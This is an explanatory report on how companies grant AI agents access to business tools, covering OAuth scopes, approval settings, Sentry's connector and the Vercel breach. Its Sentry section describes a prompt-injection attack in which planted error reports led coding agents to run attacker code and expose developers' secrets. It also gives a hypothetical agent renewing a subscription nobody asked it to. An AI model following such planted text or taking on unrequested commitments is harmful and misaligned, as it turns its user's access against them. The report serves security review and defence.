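# Enterprise trust in AI agents with access to business tools: permissions, audit trails and repeated security approvals

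## What a company grants when it connects an agent to its systems

An AI agent is software built on a language model that chooses and carries out steps in other systems to reach a goal. If an employee asks why a customer paid twice, the agent may search the ticket system, open the customer's record, read two invoices and draft a reply, without anyone having specified those steps in advance. Companies now connect agents to their document stores, error trackers, ticket systems and customer records. For each connection, someone has to decide what the agent may read, what it may change, and when it must stop and ask for approval.

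A connector is a link that lets an agent read from or act in a business system. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, offers connectors that create issues in the project tracker Linear, send messages in Slack and search files in Google Drive. Many connectors present their tools to the agent through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard. According to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), developers were downloading MCP's software kits more than 400 million times a month by July 2026, a fourfold increase within the year.

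Through a connector, an agent can normally access only what the employee who connected it can access. Anthropic notes one exception, a custom connector that runs on a shared credential, which gives the agent the same access regardless of who is asking. Even without a shared credential, the agent may have more access than it needs. Someone who has spent ten years at a company can probably open far more than today's task requires, and the agent gets all of that access unless somebody narrows it. This conflicts with the principle of least privilege, under which an actor gets only the permissions its task needs.

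### One grant, from consent screen to first call

Most connectors to business software rely on OAuth, the standard by which a person or company lets one application act in another without handing over a password. Before OAuth, people handed over the password, and *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) lists the problems this caused. The outside application had to store the password, typically in clear text, and gained far more access than it needed. The owner could shut out one application only by changing the password, which shut out all the others too.

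In Hardt's example of the remedy, a printing service needs someone's photographs. The owner signs in at a server that the photo site trusts, and that server issues the printing service a token, a credential that proves the owner granted access and covers only what they agreed to.

Now put an agent in the place of the printing service and a company's document store in the place of the photo site. An employee asks the agent to summarise a project brief. Under the July 2026 rules in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), a first connection runs roughly like this:

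1. The agent's software calls the document store without a token. The store refuses, and its refusal names the scope that the call needs, for instance `files:read`. A scope is a named permission attached to an OAuth grant.
2. The software looks up which authorisation server issues tokens for that store. It opens the employee's browser there, asks for the scope, and states where it intends to use the token.
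3. The employee signs in. In a company this often happens through the identity provider, the central sign-on service that knows each employee's groups and roles.
4. A consent screen lists the permissions that the software wants. The employee agrees or declines.
5. After a yes, the browser carries a code back to the software, which exchanges it for an access token and, in many cases, a refresh token.
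6. The software repeats its first call with the access token attached. The store checks that the token is valid and meant for this store, then returns the brief.

The employee's password never reaches the agent, and the employee has seen one sign-in and one list of permissions.

The software uses the access token to make calls, and the token expires after a limited time. The software uses the refresh token only to get new access tokens, and sends it only to the authorisation server. When an access token expires, the software can fetch another in the background, without a second consent screen. Google tells developers to store the refresh token for future use. Unified.to's *Why Google OAuth Returns* (2026), a software vendor's summary of Google's rules, lists some of the events that invalidate a refresh token: six months without use, withdrawal by the user, or a password change if the token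 covers Gmail. An agent that somebody uses every week will never reach the six-month limit.

Scopes limit what a token can do. A token for Google Calendar does not give access to Google Contacts, though the holder can use it on the calendar repeatedly. But a scope such as `files:read` does not record the purpose of the access, such as an employee wanting a summary of one brief. In *AI Identity*, a review of identity standards for agents, Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) judge that OAuth handles a single hop of delegation well, in which a person authorises one application, but find that it has no mapping between scopes and an agent's capabilities.

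### Why the decision is a heavy one

Office workers have clicked through consent screens for calendar add-ons and survey tools for years, and those grants also persisted. A Google Workspace grant led to the breach at the cloud company Vercel. Agents make more use of persistent access. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body that hosts MCP, observes that traditional OAuth deployments often assumed fairly short interactions between a user and an application, while an agent's task may run for a long time, cross several systems and need further privileges along the way. The employee doesn't need to be present. OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT* explains that a new Gmail message or a post in a Slack channel can start a ChatGPT task that works through the connected account.

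Administrators can freely reverse connector settings, as Anthropic's course for them says, but a disclosure made while access is open may be permanent. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security chiefs, warns that disclosure cannot always be undone. If an agent has sent a customer's medical history to an outside address, revoking its token prevents further leaks but does not undo the first. Anthropic reasonably ranks read access as the lower risk because a reader cannot overwrite anything, but an agent that can only read a system can still leak its data if it has a way to send that data outside the company.

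The agent also chooses how to complete a task. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes an assistant that has to prepare a report from approved records and deliver it to a named recipient. It can process the records locally or pass them to a hosted service. Both methods produce the report, but the second gives the records to another party. Zhou and Zhang conclude that access to a document need not include authority to transmit it. A read scope on the document store cannot restrict the agent to local processing, since the agent reads the same records either way.

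Outsiders can also influence what an agent does. Prompt injection is text in a document or tool result that an agent wrongly treats as an instruction. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* that the usual defences, such as detectors and special training, try to add a distinction between instructions and data to a technology that has none. It suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a helper that an attacker can trick into using its authority for the attacker's benefit. When a company connects an agent to its systems, that authority comes from the employee's token, and the misleading text might arrive in an ordinary support ticket.

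Connecting an agent can still be reasonable, but the alternatives are worth comparing first. For repetitive tasks, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly with American, British, Canadian and New Zealand agencies, advises companies to consider the full range of solutions, including cutting out low-value processes, because the alternatives may carry less risk than an agent.

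### A subscription renewal, met three ways

OpenAI's guide uses invoice processing, one such repetitive task, to show how an agent differs from both a person and an ordinary program. An employee compares each invoice with the purchase order and vendor record, and asks someone about any detail that looks odd. Conventional software applies fixed validation and payment rules. An agent interprets the invoice and related letters, then chooses which of its tools to use. All three reach the same result when the invoice is approved.

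Then a document-signing subscription comes up for renewal, and invoice processing may stall without it. The employee recognises that renewing is a new commitment and takes it to someone with the authority to make it. The conventional program stops because its rules do not cover renewals. The agent may infer that renewing the subscription supports its task, and try to pay.

A renewal can pass every technical check if the vendor is on the approved list and the amount is below the limit. But renewing means entering a contract, which nobody asked the agent to do. OpenAI's test is whether the renewal was part of the task, regardless of what the payment system would allow. Its remedy is to tie the agent's authority to the task and require approval from outside the agent for any new commitment.

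This invented example involves no attacker and no obvious malfunction. The agent made a plausible but wrong guess about what would help. A lower payment limit would catch the error only by chance, and would also delay legitimate invoices. The payment system receives the vendor and the amount but not the task, so someone would still have to build a way to supply that information.

### Reachable surface, blast radius and maximum completed effect

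OpenAI's guide defines three measures for comparing deployments. The reachable surface is the data and systems an agent can access, the actions it can take and the destinations it can reach. The effective blast radius is the harm still possible with all enforced controls in place. The maximum completed effect is the most consequential outcome the agent can cause before a person or system independent of it must make another decision.

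The guide's test case is an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies. Its reachable surface includes every case it can open, with any complaints, addresses and payment details in it, and the outgoing message. Requiring a staff member to approve each reply reduces the risk of sending a wrong one, but the agent has already read the case by then, and approval doesn't cover other ways data can leave the company. For example, OpenAI tells users that ChatGPT can use information from connected apps to inform its web searches, and those search queries leave the company. The effective blast radius is therefore larger than the approval step suggests. To shrink it, the company has to limit which cases the agent can open and where it can send anything.

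The most an agent can do on its own depends on which of its actions need an independent decision. Without the approval step, it can send one customer's records to another, whereas with it, the worst it can do through the reply channel is write a bad draft. But if web search is unchecked, the agent can still leak whatever data a search query can carry.

Only enforced controls count in these calculations. Instructing the agent to leave out payment details may improve its drafts, but OpenAI treats instructions as guidance and relies on independent controls for containment. The three measures help a security team rank its deployments, but the guide gives no scale for them, so the team must decide what level is too high.

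### Three levels of approval

Companies face the approval question at three levels, and a yes at one level does not carry over to the next.

Product review is the security assessment a company makes before it allows an agent product or a connector. The security team usually does the assessment, and an administrator enables the product or connector. In Claude, an owner of the company's account must enable a connector before members can use it. For write access, Anthropic suggests also getting sign-off from the person who owns the risk to the data. In Anthropic's example, an invented company called Pluto gives every group read-only access to the drive and the wiki. Because Pluto's engineers file tickets all day, they may also write to the ticket tracker, with the risk owner's consent. Engineers who work on payments may only read it.

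Default settings affect what a company grants more than they should. According to OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps*, new apps are generally off by default for ChatGPT Enterprise customers and on by default for Business customers. A Business customer can therefore skip the review without meaning to. Companies that do review an app must decide again whether to allow it when the product changes, for instance when a connector that could only read gains a write action. OpenAI's security guide has a checklist for such changes. Administrators can also make part of this decision in advance, with a ChatGPT setting that allows new read actions automatically and holds back new write actions.

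The click in step 4 of the walk-through is a connection approval, the consent that links an agent to one system. An employee gives it for their own work account, or an administrator gives it for everybody. Some of ChatGPT's connections to Microsoft products need consent in Entra, Microsoft's identity provider, and the person who runs the ChatGPT workspace may not be able to grant it. The Entra administrator can only accept or cancel the entire request, so any unwanted permissions have to be removed in ChatGPT beforehand.

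A connection approval can expire or no longer cover the access an app requests. The refresh token may stop working, or the company may require frequent sign-ins. Google warns developers that organisations on its cloud platform can limit sessions to between one and 24 hours. If a developer changes an app's scopes after installation, a workspace owner or app manager may have to review it again, as Slack's *Manage app requests for your workspace* explains. According to Slack's developer documentation, an app approved for a whole organisation needs re-approval after any scope change.

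An agent's work can also trigger a new request for permission. For example, if an agent with permission only to read files tries to save one, the server returns an insufficient-scope error. Under MCP, software acting for a user should then request a token with more scopes, a procedure called step-up authorisation, and the employee may see the consent screen again in the middle of a task.

Google recommends that an application ask for calendar access only when the user presses the button to add an event. Applying least privilege to an agent in this way means more interruptions later. To reduce them, the Model Context Protocol specification advises servers to name all the missing scopes at once, so that the user doesn't have to go through authorisation several times for one operation. It also has the software request its earlier scopes together with the new ones, so that it keeps the access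 it already had. A connection that often requests more scopes will therefore tend to accumulate access.

Action approval is a yes or no to a single step while the agent is working. The employee using the agent usually answers, but administrators influence how often approval is needed. ChatGPT's settings range from "Always ask", through options that let reads or low-risk actions proceed without approval, to "Allow all actions", which OpenAI describes as an elevated risk and leaves out of the standard workspace-wide menu. In Claude, an owner marks each tool "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked", and if a member's role has a stricter setting, that setting applies. Approval requests are designed to recur when the agent reaches another step of the same kind. People who must approve many steps in a row pay less attention to each, which is known as approval fatigue.

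An agent keeps the same access when an employee picks "Always ask", though the employee might assume it has less. OpenAI explains that the setting only affects when ChatGPT asks before using the access an app already has. To remove that access, the employee has to disconnect the app or an administrator has to shut it off. Administrators can make a similar mistake when they tighten ChatGPT's policy on new actions. The consent already on file with the provider remains in place, so a token can still carry permissions that the company no longer uses and may have forgotten.

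## An error tracker: how Sentry's connector divides permissions

Some connectors deliberately hold a token with more permissions than the agent may use. Sentry runs an error tracker, a service that collects a report each time a customer's software fails. Its MCP connector keeps a fairly powerful token on a server that Sentry controls and gives the agent a weaker one.

### What an agent finds there

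Suppose an online shop's checkout page crashes. The report sent to Sentry usually contains a stack trace, which lists the functions that were running when the program failed. Sentry calls each report an event and groups similar events into an issue, which someone can assign, resolve or ignore. If the shop has linked its code repository, Sentry can also point to the commits, or recorded code changes, that most likely caused the crash.

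Some of this is personal data. Redpanda, a data software company, offers its own Sentry connector. Its *Sentry Managed MCP Server* warns that event tags can contain user-supplied values. The commit data includes authors' names and email addresses.

Developers want an agent to read all this so they don't have to copy stack traces into its window by hand. Sentry suggests asking the agent to find every unresolved crash in an app, or to check one source file for errors and propose solutions. The agent can also call Seer, Sentry's own AI debugger. Sentry designed the connector mainly for coding agents with a person in the loop, according to *Sentry MCP*, the introduction to the connector's code.

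### Two tokens for one connection

In the earlier document store example, the agent's software received a token and used it to call the store. Sentry's connector adds a server between the agent's software and Sentry, and Sentry's *Security* explains how that server divides the permissions.

A developer first sees the connector's own consent screen and chooses which groups of tools the agent may use. The connector then sends the developer to Sentry's sign-in. Sentry issues an access token and a refresh token to the connector's server, which encrypts and stores them. The server then issues a separate token to the agent's software. The agent uses this token to call the connector, and only the connector uses the Sentry access token to call Sentry's programming interface (API).

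The server-side token has the same four scopes for everyone: `org:read`, `project:write`, `team:write` and `event:write`. In Sentry, a write scope includes the matching read scope, so the token can read errors and change the status of issues.

The agent-side token carries narrower permissions of two kinds. Sentry calls the groups of tools "skills", and they determine what the agent can do. SecureAuth sells a gateway that companies can place between their agents and their connectors, and SecureAuth's *Sentry* lists four skills on the consent screen:

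- Inspect Issues & Events, for reading errors, performance traces, releases and project details
- Seer, for automated analysis of a fault's cause
- Triage Issues, for resolving, assigning and updating issues
- Manage Projects & Teams, for creating and modifying projects, teams and the keys that applications use to report errors

The other restriction limits where the agent can work. A developer can connect through a general address or through one that names a single organisation or project. The connector checks this limit on every request. Sentry recommends limiting a connection to one project when possible, but the setup commands in its main documentation all use the general address, so a developer who copies them gets no such limit.

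Sentry gives three reasons for always requesting the same four scopes. Its scopes are coarse compared with the connector's own permissions, one token has to support every tool that the granted skills could enable, and the server reuses that token for later calls and renewals. These are good reasons for having skills as well as scopes, but weaker reasons for giving write scopes to a connection that will only read. The developer picks the skills before the connector asks Sentry for a token, so the connector could in principle request fewer scopes when the developer picks only Inspect.

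### An agent that may read one project

Suppose a developer at the online shop can open two projects in Sentry, `checkout` and `payroll`. She connects her coding agent through the address for `checkout` and leaves only Inspect selected. The table shows what happens when the agent then attempts various actions.

| What the agent tries | Result | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Search for unresolved crashes in `checkout` | Works | Inspect covers searching, the project matches, and Sentry lets the developer see it |
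| Mark a crash as resolved | Tool unavailable | The connector offers that tool only with Triage |
| Read errors in `payroll` | Refused | The connector's project limit |
| Use its token at the organisation-wide address | Refused | The connector's project limit |
| Search `checkout` after the developer has lost access to it | Refused | Sentry's API, which checks the developer's own permissions |

Only the connector stops the agent from resolving a crash or reading `payroll`. The server-side token has the scopes for both actions, and the developer is allowed to do both herself. If a bug in the connector let either call through, Sentry's API would carry it out. The API provides a second check only when the developer, like the agent, lacks the permission.

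Renewing the agent's token does not widen its access, because the connector reuses the skills and limit it stored at the start. If Sentry stops accepting the server-side token, the connector makes the developer authorise the connection again.

Narrow limits are less convenient for the developer. A token for the `checkout` address does not work for `payroll`, so if she later needs help with both, she has to add a second connection or switch to a broader one. Someone who works across ten projects will be tempted to use the general address. Even a one-project, read-only connection does not specify which crash the agent should look at. PAUTH, a research proposal, would tie permission to a single task.

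### If the server-side token leaked

A thief who obtained the server-side token could bypass the skills and the project limit by calling Sentry's API directly, because the connector enforces both. Going by the scope table in Sentry's *Permissions & Scopes*, the thief could read events in `checkout`, `payroll` and any other project open to the developer. They could also resolve or reassign issues, perhaps hiding a serious fault from the team, and create or modify projects and teams as far as the developer's role allows.

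The thief could not use the token to delete projects, teams or issues, because that requires admin scopes. The token also lacks the scopes needed to change the organisation's settings or membership. The thief could not rewrite the error reports either, because nobody can edit an event in Sentry after it arrives.

The agent-side token would be much less useful to a thief. In the developer's case, it gives access only to the Inspect tools in `checkout`. It contains the Sentry credentials, but Sentry encrypts them, so the agent's software cannot read them or use them on its own.

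Sentry's arrangement therefore keeps the powerful credential off developers' laptops. However, the connector's server holds one such credential for each connected user, which makes it a more attractive target than any single laptop. The arrangement is probably still better for most companies, because laptops are numerous and hard to monitor, but those companies then depend on how well Sentry protects that server.

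A developer can also bypass the arrangement. *Sentry MCP* describes how the agent's software can pass its own Sentry token to the connector, which forwards the token without storing it. If the token has only read scopes, Sentry's API itself should reject any write. But the agent's software now holds the token, the connector enables all active skills unless someone narrows the selection, and the developer has to manage the token's expiry and renewal. Sentry does not allow changes to a personal token's scopes after it is created, so a developer who granted too many has to create a new token.

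### From scopes to skills

Sentry's *Permissions and Scopes*, an earlier document, describes the three levels of access the agent had before the connector used skills, each defined by scopes. The default was read-only. A developer could add issue triage, which added `event:write`, or project management, which added `project:write` and `team:write`. The connector already requested all the scopes it might need from Sentry and narrowed them afterwards, so the change to skills affected only the agent's side.

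Sentry describes skills as a mapping from "user-friendly capabilities" to the technical permissions of its API. A developer is more likely to understand "Triage Issues" than `event:write`. Skills can also separate actions that share a scope. In the earlier document's list of tools, searching for issues and running a Seer analysis both needed `event:read`, so a developer could not allow the search without also allowing the analysis. With skills, a developer can select Inspect and leave out Seer. Sentry still puts the old scope list on tokens so that older software keeps working, but skills now determine which tools an agent gets.

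The default seems to grant more access than it used to. On the consent screen that SecureAuth describes, all four skills are already selected, so a developer who clicks "Approve" without changing anything lets the agent modify projects and teams. Other agent software may show a different starting selection. In its main documentation, Sentry tells developers that they can choose among tool groups, but presents this as a way to keep irrelevant tools out of the agent's context window, the text a model can take in at once. A developer could easily read that as advice about performance and miss that the same choice decides what the agent may change.

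Companies that use SecureAuth's gateway can add their own restrictions. The tool list shows nine Sentry tools, of which only the one for updating issues openly changes anything. Another tool can run whatever the agent finds in a larger catalogue of Sentry tools, some of which can also make changes. SecureAuth therefore advises companies that want read-only access to block both. If they blocked only the update tool, the agent could still use the catalogue's write tools, including any that Sentry adds later. This complicates the security review that companies repeat when a connector changes.

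As with ChatGPT's settings, tightening the gateway's policy doesn't change the grant itself, so the developer's approval of Manage Projects & Teams still applies at Sentry.

### A connector that requests only read scopes

Redpanda's connector requests only `org:read`, `project:read` and `event:read`. Its tools can list issues, open stack traces, compare releases and find suspect commits, but none can resolve an issue or leave a comment. Each employee signs in with their own Sentry account. If someone stole the token that Redpanda's gateway stores for the developer at the online shop, they could read her projects, but Sentry's API would reject any attempt to resolve an issue.

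Redpanda's connector, on the other hand, can be limited to one organisation but not to a single project, so an agent connected through it could read `payroll` as well as `checkout`. Redpanda's design is safer for a company worried about changes to its error tracker. Sentry's project limit is more useful if the company is worried about confidential data in a particular project, as long as the connector enforces the limit properly.

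Sentry might prefer a fixed, broad set of scopes because it avoids repeated consent. If an administrator adds a required scope to Redpanda's read-only connector after employees have connected, each of them has to consent again. Sentry's connector already holds the write scopes, so a developer who later wants Triage has to choose skills again but doesn't need wider permissions from Sentry. Redpanda's approach follows least privilege more closely but tends to require more consent screens.

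### When the error report contains instructions

These limits all concern what an agent can do inside Sentry. In June 2026 Tenet Security, an AI agent security company, showed that an agent reading from Sentry could do harm outside it.

An error tracker has to accept reports from software running on other people's devices, so an outsider can submit a false one. Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) describes how researchers planted text in error events that resembled Sentry's own advice on fixing a fault. When developers asked their coding agents to deal with open errors, the agents treated the text as guidance and ran the code it pointed to with the developers' privileges. An attacker could use this kind of prompt injection to reach cloud keys, code repository credentials and other secrets on the developers' machines.

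Tenet found at least 2,388 organisations whose Sentry projects would accept such events and so could receive a planted report. The figure does not measure how many had connected an agent that could run commands, or how many were victims.

The attack had an 85% success rate in what The Hacker News (2026) describes as controlled tests against more than 100 organisations. The targets were real, and Tenet reports that agents ran its code at organisations ranging from Fortune 500 companies to independent developers. But Tenet writes in its own post that more than 100 *agents* acted on the planted errors, so it is unclear whether the 85% refers to organisations, agents or individual attempts. The agents included Claude Code, Cursor and Codex, three of the most widely used, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents*. Tenet has a commercial interest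 in the problem looking serious, but even a much lower rate would be worrying because the attack requires no break-in at the target. CPO Magazine's *Over 100 AI Coding Agents Taken Over Via New “Agentjacking” Attack* says it is unclear whether anyone has used the technique outside the tests.

Tenet informed Sentry on 3 June, six days before publishing. According to The Next Web's *Agentjacking*, Sentry acknowledged the problem but called it "technically not defensible" and did not fix the underlying cause. It only added a filter that blocks a particular string of text, which is a weak remedy because an attacker can presumably use other words. Sentry's broader position is easier to defend. Customers need free text in their error reports, and The Next Web points out that support tickets and documentation carry the same risk, so agents would still be exposed even if Sentry fixed its own product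 completely.

Sentry's *Security* has a section on prompt injection. The connector checks the inputs to its tools, and the tools do not run commands that users supply. Neither measure would have stopped what Tenet demonstrated, because the connector only delivered the text, and the agents ran the code through their own access to the developer's command line.

The skills and the project limit would not have helped either. An agent with only Inspect, confined to `checkout`, would still read a false report sent to `checkout`. Redpanda's connector would also pass event text to the agent, though Tenet's tests used Sentry's own connector. Telling the agents to ignore untrusted data made no difference in the tests.

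So read-only access to one tool can be dangerous when the agent has other powers. An assistant that can only read Sentry might give a developer bad advice after reading a planted report. A coding agent with the same Sentry permissions, a command line and a network connection can act on the report and send the developer's credentials to a stranger. A company that reviews the Sentry connector and the command line separately could reasonably approve both and miss this risk. It has to estimate how much damage the agent could do with all its tools together. Tenet advises asking which connected tools return untrusted data, and what would prevent that data from causing code to run.

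Tenet also argues that existing security products miss the attack because every step in it is authorised. That may be true of the products it names, such as firewalls, but some controls should still help. Requiring approval before the agent runs a command gives the developer a chance to notice that an error report contains a strange request. Running the agent in a sandbox, a closed-off environment, is less certain protection. CPO Magazine reports that sandboxed agents also followed the planted instructions. The harm they could then do would depend on which credentials and network connections the sandbox left open.

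The most thorough precaution would be to have one agent read the errors and another, with no access to error reports, change the code. But developers usually connect a coding agent to Sentry so that it can do both. If the first agent passed its diagnosis directly to the second, planted text might go with it. Someone would have to check the diagnosis first, and the developer would again be moving information between windows by hand.

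## A document store: the Google Workspace grant behind the Vercel breach

An agent reading an error tracker sees mostly information about faulty software, but a document store can hold anything employees have written down, including contracts, salaries and passwords. In April 2026 Vercel, which hosts other companies' websites and applications, disclosed a breach through Google Workspace, Google's package of company email, calendars and documents. An employee had connected their Workspace account to an AI product.

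### What an agent inherits

An agent that inherits an employee's access can read files the employee has never heard of. Suppose the finance team shares a salary spreadsheet with the whole company by mistake. Hardly anyone notices, because nobody looks for it. Then a manager asks an agent what it would cost to hire two more designers, and the agent searches every file within reach and bases its answer on colleagues' pay. The agent has broken no access rule, but by searching so widely it makes the finance team's mistake far more likely to matter.

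Correcting the spreadsheet's sharing settings would solve this particular problem. A company can also limit how much of the store an agent reaches. Google's *Requesting Minimum Scopes* describes the permissions that an app can request for Google Drive, the document store in Workspace. These three matter most here:

| Scope | Files the app can reach | What the app can do | Google's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
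| `drive` | Everything in the user's Drive | View, change, delete and share | Restricted |
| `drive.readonly` | Everything in the user's Drive | View and download | Restricted |
| `drive.file` | Files the user opens or creates with the app | View and change | Non-sensitive |

An app with the first scope can "do the same things you can do", according to the consent text, which also warns that a Drive may contain financial records, medical reports and tax information. Google puts developers who request restricted scopes through stricter verification, and also requires a security assessment if they store or transmit the data on servers.

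Google encourages developers to use `drive.file`, under which the user typically chooses files in a picker window. It says some apps request the broad scopes by mistake when the narrow one would do. Developers of agents may have a stronger reason to request them, because an employee who asks which supplier contracts end this year may not know where those contracts are and so can't select them in advance. Google accepts `drive.readonly` in such cases, but only if the developer can justify not using per-file selection.

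The per-file scope lets an app change the chosen files, so in that respect it is broader than read-only access to the whole Drive. As with the two Sentry connectors, the choice depends on whether the company worries more about leaks or unwanted changes, though read-only access to the whole Drive exposes much more to anyone who steals the token.

### From Context.ai to Vercel's customers

Context.ai makes AI agents for office work. In June 2025 it released AI Office Suite, a consumer product whose agents built presentations, documents and spreadsheets. Users could also let the agents act in their other applications through another company's service. According to Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026), at least one Vercel employee signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions. The statement does not give the date or list the scopes.

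The attack probably began in February 2026, on the computer of a Context.ai employee. Hudson Rock's *Vercel Breach Linked to Infostealer Infection at Context.ai* describes an infection with Lumma Stealer, malware that collects saved logins. The browser history showed that the employee had been downloading cheats for the game Roblox, a common source of such malware. The malware stole logins for Google Workspace and several developer services.

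Hudson Rock calls it "highly probable" that the attacker got in this way, mainly because its database contains no other such infection at Context.ai. The inference is reasonable, but the evidence is circumstantial, and Hudson Rock sells services for detecting stolen logins. *The Vercel Breach* (2026), an analysis by another security company, Trend Micro, marks the infection as confirmed and lists Context.ai's statement among its sources, but that statement does not mention an infection.

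In March, Context.ai found an intruder in its Amazon cloud environment. It hired the security firm CrowdStrike, notified one customer it had identified as affected, and shut down the consumer product. It did not yet realise that the intruder had probably also taken OAuth tokens belonging to some of the product's users. Context.ai worked this out on 19 April, using information from Vercel and its own further investigation. The affected users therefore went about a month without any warning to revoke access.

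The attacker appears to have used one of those tokens to enter Vercel's Google Workspace. According to Vercel's security bulletin (2026), the attacker then took over the employee's Workspace account, used it to get into the same employee's account on Vercel's platform, and from there moved into Vercel's internal systems.

Vercel has not explained how the attacker got from a token, which does not contain the employee's password, to control of two accounts. Trend Micro suggests that the attacker may have used Vercel's single sign-on, found credentials in the employee's email or documents, or gone through another connected tool. If the credentials were in a document, a narrower Drive scope might have stopped the attack at that point.

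Accounts of the original grant also differ. The Hacker News (2026) reports an analysis by OX Security that traces the breach to a Context.ai browser extension, which the employee installed and signed into with a work account. The extension, which Google removed from the Chrome Web Store on 27 March, had its own grant to read Drive files. Context.ai instead blames the Office Suite connection. Its account fits better with Vercel's bulletin, in which Vercel tells other companies to look for a different grant from the extension's.

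### What the attacker reached

Vercel's customers store environment variables on its platform. These are settings that an application reads when it runs, and they often include database passwords and keys for other services. Customers could mark a variable as "sensitive" so that nobody could read its value back. The attacker listed and decrypted variables that were not marked sensitive. Vercel found no evidence that the attacker had read the sensitive ones.

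The default made this worse because new variables were not marked sensitive unless the customer chose that setting, and people adding a database password in a hurry often leave settings alone. Vercel has since reversed the default, according to The Hacker News.

Each exposed key could open another system, so the customers had to replace their keys, though many of the people doing this had presumably never heard of Context.ai. Deleting a Vercel project was not enough, because a stolen database password still works on the database. According to Trend Micro, older deployments of an application also keep using the old key until the customer redeploys the application.

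Vercel first described the affected customers as a "limited subset", and later found a small number of additional compromised accounts. It also found some customer accounts with signs of compromise that it believes were unrelated to the incident. It closed the case on 16 October without publishing a total. Vercel worked with GitHub, Microsoft and two other organisations to check the software packages it publishes, and found no tampering. The check mattered because Vercel maintains Next.js, a widely used framework for building websites, and a malicious version could have reached companies far beyond its own customers.

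The person selling the data claimed much more. On 19 April someone using the name of ShinyHunters, a well-known hacking group, offered to sell Vercel's databases, access keys, employee accounts and source code for $2 million, according to SecurityWeek's *Next.js Creator Vercel Hacked*. Trend Micro lists further claims, including about 580 employee records and internal communications, and treats all of them as unverified. Vercel's bulletin does not address them.

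The seller may not belong to ShinyHunters. Hackread's *Vercel Breach Linked to Context.ai, ShinyHunters Says It’s Not Involved* (2026) reports that the group denies involvement. CyberScoop's *Vercel’s security breach started with malware disguised as Roblox cheats* reports that Austin Larsen, an analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, also thinks the seller is probably an imposter. That weakens the seller's claims but doesn't disprove them, because an imposter could still have real data.

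One Vercel customer reported receiving a warning from OpenAI about a leaked key on 10 April, nine days before Vercel announced the breach. The customer said the key had never existed anywhere except on Vercel. If this is accurate, at least one customer's key had leaked before Vercel told anyone to replace theirs. Trend Micro cautions that a single report does not prove that Vercel knew of the breach by 10 April.

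### Why multi-factor login did not help

Multi-factor login requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, when someone signs in. At Google, this happens before the consent screen, and a web app can later renew its access without the employee. The Vercel employee could have passed every check on the day of the sign-up, but whoever held the token later did not face those checks.

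Yagub Rahimov, chief executive of the security company Polygraf AI, also told IT Brief UK that the attacker used a valid token and so didn't need to get around multi-factor login. That explains how the attacker got into Workspace, but not necessarily how they then got into the employee's Vercel account. A further check might have helped there, but Vercel has published too little to tell. Vercel's advice that customers turn on multi-factor login is sound, but it addresses stolen passwords, and this breach began with a stolen token.

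When a user changes their Google password, Google revokes both access and refresh tokens that cover the user's mail, according to its *Automatic OAuth 2.0 token revocation upon password change*. A token for Drive alone would keep working. Trend Micro's statement that OAuth tokens survive password changes is therefore wrong for Google tokens that cover mail. If "Allow All" covered Gmail, a routine password change after the theft would have cut the attacker off from Workspace data, provided the attacker had not already taken over the account itself.

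Action approvals would not have made a difference either. Even if Context.ai's agents had asked the employee before opening each file, the attacker could have bypassed those requests by using the token directly with Google. Someone who stole Sentry's server-side token could bypass approvals in much the same way.

### A grant with no end date

The sign-up gave an outside company permission to use a work account, with no stated task or end date, though the employee may have thought of it as trying out a tool. Neither company has said whether the employee was still using Office Suite in March 2026. Stopping weeks earlier would not have affected the token, because Google has no way of knowing that someone has lost interest in a product.

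By closing the product, Context.ai could shut down the servers that held its users' tokens, but the attacker already had copies. Someone had to revoke the grants to make those copies useless, and Context.ai's statement does not mention doing so in March.

Google's six-month limit on unused refresh tokens is a weak safeguard here. An agent working in the background can keep its token valid after the employee has lost interest, and a thief who uses the token presumably keeps it valid too. Office Suite was also less than a year old at the time of the intrusion, so an employee who had tried it once in the autumn and forgotten it could still have had a working grant in March.

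### The setting that would have blocked the connection

A Google Workspace administrator can choose among three settings for apps that the company has not configured. The default lets employees connect any third-party app. The second lets them sign in to an app with their work account, provided it requests only their name, email address and profile picture. The third blocks all such apps until an administrator configures them.

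Either of the stricter choices would have stopped the employee from granting "Allow All", unless an administrator had already approved Context.ai. Context.ai similarly says in its statement that Vercel's settings appear to have allowed the grant. CyberScoop notes that each company at least partly blames the other. Both are partly right, because Context.ai lost the tokens and Vercel let one employee give an outside company broad access to a work account.

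The second choice is probably the best starting point for most companies. Employees can sign in to a new scheduling tool or training site without waiting for approval, and the administrator only has to step in when an app requests access to company data. The third is safer, but it delays harmless sign-ins and gives the administrator a request to review for each one.

These choices apply when someone tries to sign in. To cut off existing connections, an administrator can mark Drive as a restricted service. Apps that the company hasn't trusted then stop working, and Google revokes their tokens. This would have helped any company that discovered a forgotten Context.ai grant. It would also break every other Drive app that employees had connected without approval, so an administrator would be wise to check the list of connected apps first.

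An administrator can restrict Drive and still let employees give an unapproved app any permissions that Google doesn't list as high-risk. Google's list of high-risk Drive scopes includes `drive` and `drive.readonly` but not `drive.file`. Under this setting, the employee at Vercel could have used `drive.file` to give Context.ai's agents access to a few chosen documents. With that token, the thief could have read those documents but could not have searched the rest of the Drive for credentials.

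Blocking a connection does not stop an employee from downloading a file and uploading it to the same service by hand. The upload may still break company policy, and a breach of the service could expose the file. But the service receives only that file and no token, so an intruder could not use the upload to reach the company's other files.

### A connection that nobody reviewed

Vercel was not an enterprise customer of Context.ai, so there was no purchase to prompt a product review, and neither company mentions a review. The employee's approval of the connection was in effect the company's decision. The incident did not affect Context.ai's separate enterprise product, which ran in customers' own environments. Vercel would have learned little about the consumer product's risk by reviewing the enterprise one.

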